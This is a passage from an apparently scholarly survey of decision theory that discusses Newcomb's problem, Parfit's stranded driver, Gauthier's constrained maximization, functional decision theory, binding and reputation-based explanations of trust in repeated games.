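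Inceptive maximization still calculates expected utility causally, and Greene uses this to answer Nozick's challenge to explain why it is plainly foolish to choose a career in order to avoid having inherited a disease, but not plainly foolish to leave the $1,000. Greene uses a similar case in which a lesion, arising purely by chance, makes people likely both to smoke and to get cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. In this case, 90% of people with the lesion smoke, compared with 10% of those without it. No plan the agent could have made, however early, would have affected her chance of getting the lesion, so she may as well smoke if she enjoys it. A plan made before a prediction is different because it can change what the predictor expects. Greene therefore considers it irrational to refuse to smoke, but not to refuse the $1,000.

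He also replies to Lewis and other two-boxers, who say that the predictor has simply decided to reward irrational people. The stranger does not care how the driver reasons, and the driver suffers because of the choice he is going to make. A causal decision theorist who expected to feel terrible about cheating could pay for that reason, and the stranger would be just as willing to stop for him.

This shows that the stranger doesn't penalize rationality as such, but it doesn't yet show that paying is rational. To show that, Greene must claim that a theory of rationality should help those who follow it to succeed. He must also distinguish between two things the driver might know at his front door. The driver may keep his money if he learns that the stranger's judgment was worthless, but he must set aside the fact that the stranger has already brought him home. A straightforward maximizer will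 ask why the driver should ignore the second fact, since it bears just as directly on what paying will achieve.

Functional decision theory, which Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky presented in 2017, treats a choice as the output of a function, a procedure that takes in a situation and returns an act. The same function can operate in several places, and the theory does not appeal to an earlier point of view to justify the choice. Soares had introduced a similar idea in his blog post with two agents made from one template. Each can keep a token or give it to the other, and both gain from an exchange. A causal decision theorist reasons that her choice won't affect her copy's, so she does better to keep her token whatever the copy does. Soares argues that she can't choose separately from agents built on her template, because she is one of them, and that she should therefore compare the outcome if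 both give with the outcome if both keep.

The driver can reason about the stranger in a similar way. At his front door, he asks what would have happened if his way of deciding had led him to refuse to pay. The stranger's forecast depended on that way of deciding, so the stranger would probably have driven on. The driver again compares $899,100 with $100,000, and he pays. In the smoking case, the lesion does not depend on how the agent decides, so she smokes.

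It is hard to say when a forecast depends on someone's way of deciding. It clearly does if the stranger has worked through the driver's reasoning himself. A blush is harder to classify. The driver may blush because he knows he is going to refuse, in which case he would not have blushed had he decided differently. But something in his upbringing may also make him prone to both blushing and cheating, and then the blush is more like the lesion. Soares assumes the first possibility in his interview example, where the candidate looks shy *because* she knows that she will be timid. The stranger can predict equally well in either case, so accuracy alone does not settle whether the driver should pay according to functional decision theory.

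## The view that a useful disposition can be irrational to act on

Many philosophers agree that honest drivers get more lifts but deny that this gives the driver a reason to pay once he is home. The comparison between $899,100 and $100,000 ranks two kinds of person. At his front door, the driver is only choosing whether to pay $1,000, and the stranger has already decided whether to give him a lift.

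In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit argues against Gauthier that a useful disposition can be irrational to act on. He accepts that being trustworthy may be good for people and that it may be rational for them to make themselves trustworthy, but he denies that coming from a disposition worth having makes an act rational.

### Threats and coconuts

Promises are a poor test of Gauthier's principle, because most people already believe that one should keep them. Parfit tests it on threats instead. Two men are alone on a desert island, and both are transparent. The first becomes someone who always carries out his threats, and he tries to enslave the second by threatening to explode a bomb. The second man's only defense is to become someone who ignores all threats, since nobody gains by threatening such a person. This keeps him safe until the first man, in a momentary lapse,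 threatens to blow them both up unless he is given a coconut. If it is rational to act on any disposition that one had good reason to acquire, the second man should refuse, even though the bomb will kill him.

Gauthier at first accepted this conclusion. He later added the condition that the agent must still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made his life go better. A man about to die for refusing to hand over a coconut no longer has that reason. Parfit therefore changes the story so that ignoring threats once saved the man's life, which makes the disposition good on balance even if it kills him now. A rescue party has also just landed on the beach, so the man will soon be free if he hands over the coconut. The amended principle still implies that he should refuse.

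Gauthier could weaken his principle further and say that it is rational to act on a disposition only while having it is good for the agent. This gives a sensible answer about the coconut, but it no longer supports keeping promises. Being trustworthy benefits the driver while the stranger is judging whether to trust him, but no longer does by the time he gets home. Parfit allows that the disposition is still useful to someone who is keeping one agreement while negotiating the next. But people can break some promises quickly and in secret, and the weakened principle implies that they should break those.

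In another of Parfit's examples, Schelling's Case, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that threats have no effect on him. In this state he burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier replied that such acts are rational because they convince the robber that the man is mad. Parfit then supposes that the robber saw the man take the drug and knows what it does, so that burning the manuscripts achieves nothing. The act still comes from a condition worth being in, so Gauthier's principle still counts it as rational, which is very hard to believe.

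The coconut example is a stronger objection than the robber example to theories on which the driver should pay. The robber leaves because the man is insane, and would leave whether or not any manuscripts burned. Greene's theory and functional decision theory count benefits that depend on a forecast of the act itself, so neither has to endorse burning the manuscripts. In the coconut example, the bomber normally leaves the man alone because he expects the man to refuse, just as the stranger stops because he expects the driver to pay. If lapses like the bomber's are rare enough, refusing every threat is the best plan, and both theories imply that the man should follow it even though it will kill him.

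### Dropping a disposition once it has worked

The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh uses Gauthier's own reasoning against him. Someone adopts a cooperative disposition because it will lead others to cooperate with her. Once they have done so, the disposition can only make her worse off, and by the same principle that justified adopting it, she should now drop it. Others can foresee this, so they have no reason to cooperate with her.

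She might acquire a disposition that she cannot drop. But MacIntosh (1989) argues in *Two Gauthiers?* that the disposition then makes her cooperate without giving her a reason to, and she has "rationally causally configured" herself to behave irrationally. Parfit makes a similar point about the threat-ignorer. If the man can't bring himself to hand over the coconut, that may excuse him from some kinds of criticism, but it doesn't make his death a rational choice.

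MacIntosh (1991), in *Preference's Progress*, thinks that people can solve the problem by changing what they want. Before the game begins, an agent has reason to acquire a preference for cooperating with people who share that preference. If she succeeds, she later cooperates because that is what she most wants to do, and she is a straightforward maximizer throughout. In the desert case, the driver should come to care more about paying his debt than about $1,000. Causal decision theory would then tell him to pay. However, the solution works only for people who can change their preferences because it would benefit them, and it doesn't help a driver who still prefers the money.

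### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers ask two-boxers why, if they are so smart, they aren't rich. Lewis answers in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* that two-boxers never had a choice about the million. The second box was already empty when they came to choose, because the predictor had reserved the riches "for the irrational". Lewis follows Gibbard and Harper, who concluded that a good predictor can make irrational people rich if he pays for predicted irrationality. Lewis prefers to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" them, since the choice does not cause the payment.

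Lewis also wanted to show that one-boxers must admit this could happen to *them*. He imagined a predictor who announces that he will leave the million only if he expects the agent to make whichever choice evidential decision theory calls irrational. Evidential decision theory favors one-boxing when *m*₁ > *m*₂ + 0.001, where *m*₁ is the agent's probability that the million is there if she takes one box, *m*₂ is her probability that it is there if she takes both, and 0.001 is the ratio of the small prize to the large one.

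- If *m*₁ is above *m*₂ + 0.001, two-boxing is the irrational choice. The predictor therefore leaves the million for people he expects to take both boxes, which puts *m*₁ near 0 and *m*₂ near 1. This contradicts the assumption.
- If *m*₁ is below *m*₂ + 0.001, one-boxing is the irrational choice. The predictor leaves the million for expected one-boxers, which puts *m*₁ near 1 and *m*₂ near 0, another contradiction.
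- If the two sides are equal, neither choice is irrational and the predictor never leaves the million. Both probabilities are then near 0, and the two sides are not equal after all.

No such predictor is possible, because convincing an evidential decision theorist that riches go with a certain choice gives her a reason to make it. Lewis concluded, with regret, that the argument ends in a standoff. Two-boxers can consistently maintain that their poverty proves nothing, and one-boxers can consistently disagree. *Richness and rationality* defends the same verdict, that the taunt does not settle whether causal decision theory is adequate.

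Gibbard and Harper's open-box version of the problem gives two-boxers a better reply. When the agent can see whether the million is there, evidential decision theory also recommends taking the $1,000, so its followers end up as poor as those of causal decision theory. In a dialogue in *Riches and Rationality*, Erica, a one-boxer, asks Chloe, a two-boxer, why she isn't rich. Chloe reminds her of an earlier game in which both boxes were transparent.

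This does not conflict with Lewis's proof, which is about an agent whose choice would give her evidence about the contents of the box. In the open problem, she has already seen the contents, so her choice gives her no new evidence about them.

A promise corresponds to the version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can see what is in both boxes. Evidential and causal decision theorists would both take the $1,000 in that version, so "why ain'cha rich?" gives evidential decision theorists no advantage over causal ones where trust is concerned. If the argument supports anyone, it supports those who would leave the $1,000 even when they can see the million.

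### Binding oneself before the prediction

When the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz taught Newcomb's problem to undergraduates, he found that few of his one-boxers were evidential decision theorists. Many of the one-boxers thought that committing oneself to one-boxing would make it likely that the million was there. After some discussion, they agreed that this reasoning also supported leaving the $1,000 when both boxes were transparent.

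In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz accepts that an agent should commit herself to one-boxing if she can do so before the prediction. This follows from causal decision theory, because a commitment made then helps to cause the prediction. The agent gives up $1,000 to make it much more likely that she will get $1 million. If she can't commit herself in time, the theory recommends taking both boxes.

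Schwarz takes his idea of binding from *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2003). In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) distinguishes two things binding could mean. An agent might have an extra option, such as a button that takes her straight to the outcome of some plan, or she might have extra willpower, so that she always does what she planned. Only the extra option helps an agent who follows standard decision theory. If a plan includes an act the theory forbids, she cannot carry it out and still follow the theory, however strong her will.

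Arntzenius and his colleagues became interested in binding partly because of a case involving Eve and an apple. Satan offers her half of it, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, fast enough to make infinitely many offers within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, God will expel her from Eden, which is worth −10. Accepting one more piece cannot turn a finite number of pieces into an infinite one, so whatever she does about the others, she does better to accept each piece. She therefore eats the whole apple and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, although she could have had 0 by refusing everything. If she could bind herself to stop after ten pieces, she would get 1,023/1,024 of the apple and stay in Eden.

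Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that Eve lacks a useful ability but is not irrational. Meacham turns this into a general rule, the Binding Principle: if a decision theory gives a bad result only for agents who cannot bind themselves, the result does not count against the theory. The rule would help causal decision theorists answer the taunt about riches. Those who know that a prediction is coming and can bind themselves will do so and get rich, and the others can say they had no way to bind themselves. The driver in the desert can likewise say that nobody offered him an enforceable contract.

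Meacham thinks we should reject the Binding Principle. He compares it to an earlier principle about agents who cannot choose at random and finds similar faults in both. Schwarz is more sympathetic, since he has argued elsewhere that ideally rational agents need to be able to randomize. The complaint sounds weak coming from the driver, who wanted advice for a person with no contract. A theory of rational choice is supposed to advise people about the options they have.

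Schwarz also denies that binding makes one-boxing a rational *decision*, because a woman who has bound herself carries out her plan like an automaton when she reaches the boxes, without deciding anything. On this view, a rational person might well end up taking one box, or paying the stranger, without rationally choosing to.

### Binding oneself just in case

In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the agent learns about the prediction too late to influence it. She could still have prepared by becoming someone who takes one box in any such problem. Whether that is a good idea depends on what other problems she might meet. Schwarz describes a problem he calls Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon has tried to find out what the agent would do in *Newcomb's* problem. The demon has put a million in the opaque box if she would take both boxes there, and nothing if she would take only one.

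Everyone should take both boxes in the Revenge problem, including followers of functional decision theory. But if the demon is right, a person disposed to one-box in the original problem gets $1,000, while a person disposed to two-box gets $1,001,000. If both predictors are 90% accurate, one-boxers average $799,000 more than two-boxers in the original problem and $800,000 less in the Revenge problem. Preparing to be a one-boxer therefore pays only if the original problem is at least slightly more likely than the Revenge problem.

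Defenders of functional decision theory may call the demon unfair. Schwarz answers that both predictors favor people with a certain disposition and are equally far-fetched. They differ in that the original predictor responds to what people do in the problem he sets them, while the demon responds to what they would do in a different one. But for someone deciding what disposition to have, only how often they would meet each predictor matters. A commenter on Schwarz's post argued that people judge each other's character all the time before giving each other power or opportunities, and that vengeful demons are rare. This seems right about ordinary trust, and it is a reason to bring children up to be honest, though Schwarz's example shows that the reason depends on what the world is like.

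### Predictors that someone could build

Two-boxers have often had to defend their choice in cases with a science-fiction predictor, whose powers make it hard to say what causes what. Neal describes a predictor that would need only statistics. In one of his examples, 80% of people belong to a group in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% to a group in which 55% do. If the predictor always predicts what most of a person's group would do, it is right about 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. It can equalize these figures by predicting one-boxing for everyone in the second group and for 13.9% of the first, picked at random. It is then right about 77% of each kind, far above the 50.05% at which causal and evidential decision theory begin to differ.

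The statistics would be awkward to collect, because people may not do what they say they would. Neal's predictor therefore puts a sample of people in front of real boxes and gives them faked evidence of its accuracy. If the results show that it could not have been that accurate, it tries again on new people with a lower figure, until it can achieve the accuracy it claims. Later participants can then hear the truth, though the scheme would be expensive and dishonest to the earlier ones. Each participant must also have no reason to think herself unusual for her group, which is easier to arrange if she doesn't know how the predictor sorts people.

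Neal argues that a participant should take both boxes from a predictor like this. He starts with a simpler, *impersonal* problem in which the predictor makes a single prediction for a whole population, such as the adults of Toronto. A participant knows that either 80% or 20% of them take one box, and she considers the two equally likely. If most take one box, everyone's second box contains the million, and otherwise everyone's is empty. If she regards herself as a typical Torontonian, her own choice is evidence about the majority. Given that she takes one box, the probability that most people do is

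(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

By the evidential formula, one-boxing is worth $800,000 to her and two-boxing $201,000. One-boxers therefore expect more money than two-boxers, but in both possible versions of Toronto, every two-boxer leaves with $1,000 more than every one-boxer.

With predictions based on groups, one-boxers really are richer on average, so the taunt seems to regain its force. But the average winnings that follow from Neal's figures for the two groups look different when one separates the groups:

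| | Average for one-boxers | Average for two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| First group (80% of people) | $139,000 | $140,000 |
| Second group (20% of people) | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Everyone | about $770,000 | about $231,000 |

Two-boxers get $1,000 more than one-boxers in the same group. One-boxers are richer overall because most of them belong to the group for which the predictor always leaves the million, and nobody can join that group by taking one box.

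Neal supports the same conclusion with an argument from the philosopher John Pollock. Suppose that a gene explains the predictor's success, and that the agent can pay $500 for a test that will show which variant she has, and so what is in the second box. She will take both boxes whatever the result, so she might as well take both now and save the $500. Arif Ahmed, who defends evidential decision theory, replies that she faces a different problem after the test. Her choice is evidence about the contents of the box only before the test, so the rational choice may change afterward. Someone who insists that it cannot change is assuming that evidence of this kind doesn't matter. The separate averages for the two groups weaken Ahmed's position but don't refute it, because an agent who doesn't know her group still has to decide how to treat the evidence her choice would give her.

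### Prediction by simulation

Neal makes an exception for a predictor that simulates the agent's thoughts so fully that she cannot tell whether she is the real person or the simulation. He gives each possibility a probability of one half. Taking one box costs her $1,000 if she is real and puts a million in the real box if she is the simulation. By the causal formula, one-boxing is better by

½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500

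The argument would work with a probability far below one half. With these prizes, one-boxing comes out ahead as long as the agent thinks she has more than about a one in a thousand chance of being the simulation. But the argument also requires that, if she is the simulation, she cares how much money the real person gets. If she didn't, she would have to choose as though she were the real person, and under causal decision theory she should then take both boxes. Neal thinks such indifference would be bizarre in someone who never knows which of the two she is.

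Neal doubts that anyone could simulate a human being this well. Quantum physics rules out a perfect copy, and a small error about someone's memories might change what she decides. Copying a computer program exactly would be easy, but he regards that as a separate problem that might have a different answer.

Critch argued that a person about to betray a friend should allow for the possibility that she exists only in the friend's imagination. Neal's exception does not cover this case. If a simulation is not conscious, he says, an agent who knows that she is conscious also knows that she is not the simulation, and she should treat the prediction like one based on statistics. People who predict each other do not create conscious copies in their heads, so on Neal's account ordinary prediction gives a causal decision theorist no reason to pay the stranger.

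### A decision that comes before the prediction

Wolfgang Spohn was a two-boxer from 1976 until he came to find the usual excuse for two-boxers' poverty "self-pitying". In *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion*, he argues that causal decision theorists should take one box even from an ordinary predictor. He separates the *act* of taking a box from the *decision* to take it, the state of mind that produces the act. Everyone agrees that the act comes too late to affect the prediction, but the decision might not. If the agent has already made up her mind when the predictor examines her, her decision causes both the prediction and the act. She then has to count the million among the effects of deciding to take one box, which makes that the best decision.

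Spohn explains the idea with three stories about smoking. In the true one, smoking causes cancer, so one should not smoke. In the second, a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, and smoking is harmless, so a person who has the desire may as well smoke. In the third, the desire to smoke causes cancer by some route other than smoking. A rational person would then try not to have the desire, and without it she would not smoke. Two-boxers think Newcomb's problem is like the story about the gene, but Spohn thinks it is like the third story.

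Spohn finds Kavka's toxin puzzle an even clearer case, since the billionaire asks for a decision by midnight. He holds that being decided includes refusing to reconsider, so someone who has truly decided by midnight drinks the toxin the next day without deliberating again. Her decision is rational according to causal decision theory because it earned her the money.

Newcomb's problem fits this account less well, because the agent may never have heard of the boxes before the prediction. Spohn suggests that the agent was committed to one-boxing all along and discovers this when she deliberates, much as most people have always believed that there are no polar bears in Africa without having thought about it. He admits that this may be the weak part of his argument. Neal objects that people can reconsider a view they have long held and reach a different conclusion. If the agent can do that in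 front of the boxes, she still has a decision to make, and it comes too late to affect the prediction.

Spohn's view fits the case of the stranded driver much better, because the driver knows at the roadside what he is promising. If he can settle then whether to pay, the stranger can see that he has settled it, and the driver will pay. But in Parfit's original story the driver couldn't settle it, because he knew that he would reconsider at his front door and refuse. Spohn's advice is therefore good for people who can make a decision and stick to it. Schwarz would say that such people have bound themselves, and Spohn would say that they have decided rationally, but both expect them to pay.

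### Theories that advise their own replacement

While the driver is still at the roadside, there is little disagreement about what kind of person it would be best for him to be. Parfit points out that the ordinary self-interest theory, like Gauthier's, tells people to become trustworthy if this will be best for them. The remaining disputes about the design of agents are mostly factual, such as how well strangers can read people and whether people can change themselves. The disagreement over acts begins when the driver is home, has not bound himself and could still refuse to pay. Greene and Parfit could agree about everything that would happen if he paid or if he refused, and still disagree about what he should do. Causal and evidential decision theorists differ over closed boxes in the same way. Spohn's dispute with other two-boxers is partly factual, because it depends on whether the agent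 had already decided when the predictor examined her.

A causal decision theorist who binds herself is following her theory's advice to stop following it, and this can look like a defect in the theory. Meacham leaves open whether a decision rule should recommend itself. Gauthier's original argument also started from a theory that recommends against itself. He began with the self-interest theory, observed that it would be better for people to believe his own theory instead, and concluded that his own theory was the true one. Parfit reports an objection suggested by Shelly Kagan. The two theories are incompatible, so if the self-interest theory is true, Gauthier's is false, and if the self-interest theory is false, its advice about what to believe doesn't matter.

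Parfit adds that a demon could reward people for believing that nobody acts rationally unless he is called Bertie and is wearing a pink bow tie. The belief would then be useful but still false. The self-interest theory does guide people to the useful disposition, although it does not imply that every resulting act is rational. This answers the objection that a theory of rational choice exists to guide people and so fails by its own standard if its followers do badly.

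The replacement causal decision theory recommends also differs from the agent Greene's theory describes. Suppose a woman can bind herself at noon and will later face several open Newcomb problems. Binding herself can influence any predictor who examines her in the afternoon, so she should bind herself to leave the $1,000 in those cases. It cannot influence a predictor who examined her in the morning, so in those cases she should stay free to take the money. Greene would have her leave it in both kinds of case, since a plan made at the beginning of everything would have influenced both predictors.

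## The view that reputation and binding explain trust without Newcomb's problem

Parfit's driver will never meet the stranger again, and nobody else will hear whether he paid. Most debtors, however, will want credit again, from the same lender or from someone who knows him, and they repay with that in mind. Many game theorists think trust rests mainly on ordinary causes of this kind. What a person does today changes what others expect of her tomorrow, so causal decision theory can recommend honesty without a special theory of dispositions or plans.

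On this view, a lender still lends because he predicts that the borrower will repay. But she repays because she will want another loan later, and Newcomb's problem has no later transaction that would give the agent a similar reason.

### How much future cooperation needs

Suppose that two people play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and that after each round there is a probability δ of another. Both follow a policy called *grim*, which means cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting forever. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this policy to comments John Nash made on Flood and Dresher's original experiment. A player who always cooperates against grim expects

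R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ)

A player who defects now gets T once and P in every later round, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and collecting the terms in δ gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With the usual points, this is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. A game that continues with probability 0.5 lasts only two rounds on average. The same formula applies if the game is certain to continue but the players care less about later payoffs. In that case δ is a *discount factor*, the weight a player gives to a point that arrives one round later.

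For Hume's farmers, T − R is what a farmer loses by returning a favor, and T − P is what he gains by receiving one. The threshold for δ is therefore b/B, the loss from returning a favor divided by the gain from receiving one. A driver who kept breaking down on the same road, and who valued each lift at $1,000,000 and owed a $1,000 reward for it, would have reason to pay each time if δ were at least 0.001.

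Milder punishments deter defection only if the game is likely to last longer. *Tit for tat* starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, so it resumes cooperating one round after the other player does. An opponent who alternates between defecting and cooperating scores 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, instead of 3 every round. Alternating is unprofitable only if 3 + 3δ is at least 5, so δ must be at least two thirds.

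Repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, however long the game, because neither can gain by cooperating alone. When the players care enough about future rounds, mutual cooperation can occur in equilibrium with any frequency from never to always. Gauthier's theory had a similar gap, since his constrained maximizers also needed grounds for expecting others to be like them.

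### A small doubt in a game with a known end

The argument above fails if both players know which round is the last. Cooperating in that round can't win them cooperation later, so both defect. Nothing they do in the round before can change this, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. But in long games with a known end, real players tend to cooperate until the last few rounds.

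Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that a small doubt about the other player can make cooperation rational. In their model, one player, Row, calculates how to get as many points as possible, but the other, Column, thinks there is a small probability q that Row can play only tit for tat. On their scale, mutual defection is worth 0 and mutual cooperation 1, so the usual points become 2 for defecting alone and −0.5 for cooperating alone.

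1. A tit-for-tat player never defects just after the other player has cooperated. If Row does so, both players know that he is calculating. The backward reasoning then applies, and the rest of the game is worth 0 to each of them.
2. Suppose that n rounds remain and Row has not given himself away. Column can cooperate until Row defects, and defect from then on. This earns n points if Row is a tit-for-tat player and costs at most half a point if he is not, so Column can expect at least qn − 0.5. If Column defected in the previous round, he must first make amends, and the figure is q(n − 1) − 1.
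3. A calculating Row can imitate tit for tat. Someone who copies another player's moves never falls more than one unanswered defection behind, which is 2.5 points on this scale. Row can therefore expect at least q(n − 1) − 3.5.
4. Now suppose that Column has just cooperated. If Row defects, he gets at most 2 points, and then nothing. If he cooperates, he gets at least −0.5 now and can expect at least q(n − 2) − 3.5 from the remaining rounds. Cooperating is better when q(n − 2) − 4 is more than 2, which means that n must be more than 2 + 6/q.

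If Column thinks there is a one in ten chance that Row is a tit-for-tat player, a calculating Row will behave exactly like one as long as more than 62 rounds remain. If Column thinks the chance is one in a hundred, more than 602 rounds must remain. Column has little reason to defect against someone who will copy him. Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds in which either player defects has an upper limit that does not depend on the length of the game, so both players cooperate in nearly every round of a long enough game.

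These figures overstate how early cooperation must break down. If the payoffs are slightly different and Column is nearly certain that Row plays tit for tat, the formula allows for defection in the last ten rounds, but Kreps and colleagues expect it only in the last one.

Row will play tit for tat even if Column knows that Row is calculating, as long as Row isn't sure that Column knows. Row hopes to fool Column, and Column acts as if fooled because he profits from the cooperation too. The same happens if Row does know that Column knows, as long as Column isn't sure that Row does, and so on through any number of layers. But if Column only doubts whether Row prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting him, and both know that Column has ordinary payoffs, the players defect throughout. If each has this doubt about the other, they can cooperate until near the end, but only if each expects the other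 to do so.

Doubt about the length of the game can have a similar effect. According to *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough to allow cooperation. Andreoni and Miller tested the 1982 model in the laboratory and found that it predicted people's behavior well (*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*).

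In this model, a causal decision theorist has an ordinary reason to cooperate, because Row's cooperation in one round keeps Column cooperating in the next. But the model also requires Column to believe in a kind of player who would reciprocate Column's cooperation even in the last round, with nothing to gain from it. Such a player behaves much like one of Gauthier's constrained maximizers. The model explains why selfish people imitate faithful ones, but it assumes that someone believes, or at least might believe, in faithful people. Guttman's *Rational actors, tit-for-tat types, and the evolution of cooperation* tries to fill this gap with an evolutionary model that itself generates the uncertainty about types.

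### Commitments as extra moves

People who cannot rely on a long future can sometimes change the game before it begins by binding themselves. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, the economist Schelling recalls hitting on the idea as a graduate student that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself." He then saw it in practice repeatedly during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

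Hume's farmers could use such a move. Suppose the farmer whose corn is ripe today can leave a cow with the miller, who will keep it unless the farmer helps his neighbor tomorrow. Without the pledge, the farmer would get 5 points by staying at home tomorrow and 3 by helping. If the cow is worth more than 2 points to him, he does better to help. His neighbor can work this out and so helps today. The farmer gets 3 points if he leaves the cow and 1 if he keeps it, so he leaves it. The neighbor needs to know what the cow is worth to the farmer and that the miller is reliable, but nothing about the farmer's character. A pledge can make a threat credible in the same way.

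Gauthier's driver makes a similar move when he becomes an honest man before setting out, except that the pledge is inside his head. In *Why do people cooperate?*, the game theorist Binmore (2006) calls this sort of reasoning the "Transparent Disposition Fallacy", because it assumes that people can fix their own future conduct and that others can see they have done so. To a game theorist, choosing a disposition under those conditions is a commitment, and a complete description of the game would list it among the moves, as it would list the farmer's cow. The players can make this move only if it is on the list, in which case they are no longer in a plain prisoner's dilemma and nobody needs a new theory of rationality to recommend it.

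A follower of Gauthier could accept this account and say that real people do have the extra move. Binmore doubts this, pointing out that Darwin considered and rejected the idea that involuntary expressions reliably reveal how someone will act, and that newspapers are full of reports of successful deceptions. But successful deceptions show only that people are sometimes wrong about each other. Occasional mistakes matter little in the desert case, where strangers need to judge each other only slightly better than chance, but they matter much more in exchanges of roughly equal favors.

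### Boxes with a second round, and boxes the predictor can refill

Some writers apply the same methods to Newcomb's problem itself. Schmidt-Petri (2004), in *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners Dilemmas*, starts from Lewis's claim that Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma share a structure, with one-boxing corresponding to cooperation, and treats the predictor as the other player. Two-boxing is then right if the game is played once, and one-boxing is right if it is repeated indefinitely. He thinks Nozick's story leaves open which game the agent is in, and that people disagree because some imagine a single game and others a series.

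In the repeated boxes, the temptation is $1,001,000, the reward is $1,000,000 and the punishment is $1,000. If punishment is permanent, the formula gives a threshold of δ ≥ 0.001, so an agent should leave the $1,000 if there is at least one chance in a thousand of another round. This requirement is much weaker than the 50.05% accuracy required of the predictor. Even a committed two-boxer can accept this reasoning, because today's choice now helps to cause tomorrow's million.

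Schmidt-Petri also argues that the predictor needs no special powers to succeed. Both players face the same incentives, so they will both cooperate in the repeated game and both defect in the single one, and the prediction will match the choice either way. This explains the accuracy but fits the rest of the story less well. In the single game, the predictor would leave the box empty for everyone, so nobody would ever have found a million. And although Nozick's being has played many times, a new agent may play only once, in which case she has no future games of her own to protect.

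Weber (2016), in *A robust resolution of Newcomb's paradox*, keeps the single game but makes the order of moves uncertain. The being first puts something in the second box. The agent then chooses, thinking there is a probability p that the being can see her choice and change the contents before she opens the box. The being wants only to be right. If it does get a second turn, it will therefore leave the million for a one-boxer and nothing for a two-boxer. Let x be the amount already in the box. The agent's expected results are

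one-boxing: (1 − p)x + pB

two-boxing: (1 − p)x + b

The first term is the same for both, so one-boxing is at least as good when p ≥ b/B, or 0.001 with the usual prizes. The being knows what the agent believes, so it can work out what she will do and fill the box to match on its first turn. Its prediction is always right, though it knows nothing about her except her belief about p. An agent who thinks the chance of a second turn is below one in a thousand gets $1,000, and one who thinks it is above that gets $1,000,000.

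The agent's attitude to risk can move the threshold. For example, if she values money by its square root, the threshold is about 0.0005 by Weber's formulas. If she enjoys risk, there is a range of beliefs for which the being cannot be sure of predicting correctly, because she would one-box if the box were empty and two-box if it were full.

The one-in-a-thousand figure also appeared in Neal's case of the agent who might be a simulation. In both cases, the agent gives up b for some chance of *causing* B, and b/B is the smallest chance that makes this worthwhile. Weber says that Newcomb's problem is missing the agent's beliefs about the order of moves. Two-boxers can reply that the story already includes them, because the being has filled the boxes and will not touch them again, so p is zero and the agent should take both.

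Still, p is useful for thinking about promises. A driver who promised to pay a stranger for a lift home can ask, once he reaches his front door, how likely it is that someone could still reward him for paying. The stranger cannot take back the lift, but he might have friends in town who could reward the driver. Economists have noticed that governments face a similar problem when they can revise an announced policy after the public has acted on it.

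### Promises that everyone can see

Repeated interactions can be with different people. Hume's promise-breaker risks never being trusted again by anyone who hears of the broken promise. *Words are not Wind* (Krellner and Han, 2025) simulates a population in which a promise has no legal force and matters only because others are watching.

Their 100 players meet in random pairs. Cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises her partner's by an amount the researchers varied. Before choosing, the two may promise each other to cooperate, but the promise takes effect only if both are willing, and making it also lowers each player's payoff. Everyone sees what the pair does next. A player who keeps the promise gains a good reputation, and one who breaks it gains a bad one. Nobody judges what players do when they have made no promise. Each observer occasionally mistakes keeping a promise for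 breaking it, or the reverse, so opinions of the same player may differ.

A strategy combines a rule for promising (always, never, or only with players who have a good reputation) with a rule for cooperating (always, never, or only after a promise), which makes nine strategies. The simulation begins with a population that never promises and never cooperates. Players occasionally switch strategy at random, but otherwise they tend to copy those who are earning more.

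Cooperation prevailed in nearly every setting where the benefit exceeded the combined costs of cooperating and promising, usually at rates above 70%. The most successful strategy was to promise only to players with good reputations and to cooperate only after a promise. When the benefit was 5.5 and the promise cost 1, two such players who trusted each other each gained 3.5 from a meeting. A promise-breaker gained 4.5 at his partner's expense, but then had trouble getting promises from other players.

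The promise announces an intention and also shows observers which acts to judge. In many earlier models of reputation, a person who refuses to help a cheat may look like a cheat herself to someone who thinks well of him. In Krellner and Han's model, she can decline to promise and keep her good reputation, whatever others think of him.

Promise-breakers never disappeared, however. Careful players sometimes reject honest partners by mistake, so once nearly everyone is honest, players who make promises to anyone do slightly better and spread. Promise-breakers can easily exploit these players, so they return. Very large benefits made this problem worse, and cooperation fell somewhat when the cost of promising was small relative to the benefits. Krellner and Han suggest that this might give people a reason to spend extra on a promise, as they do with lavish weddings.

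### Last rounds, unseen acts and first meetings

Reputation gives people a reason to keep their word only if some later reward depends on it. Anyone who wants to explain trust without Newcomb's problem has to say what happens when there is no such reward.

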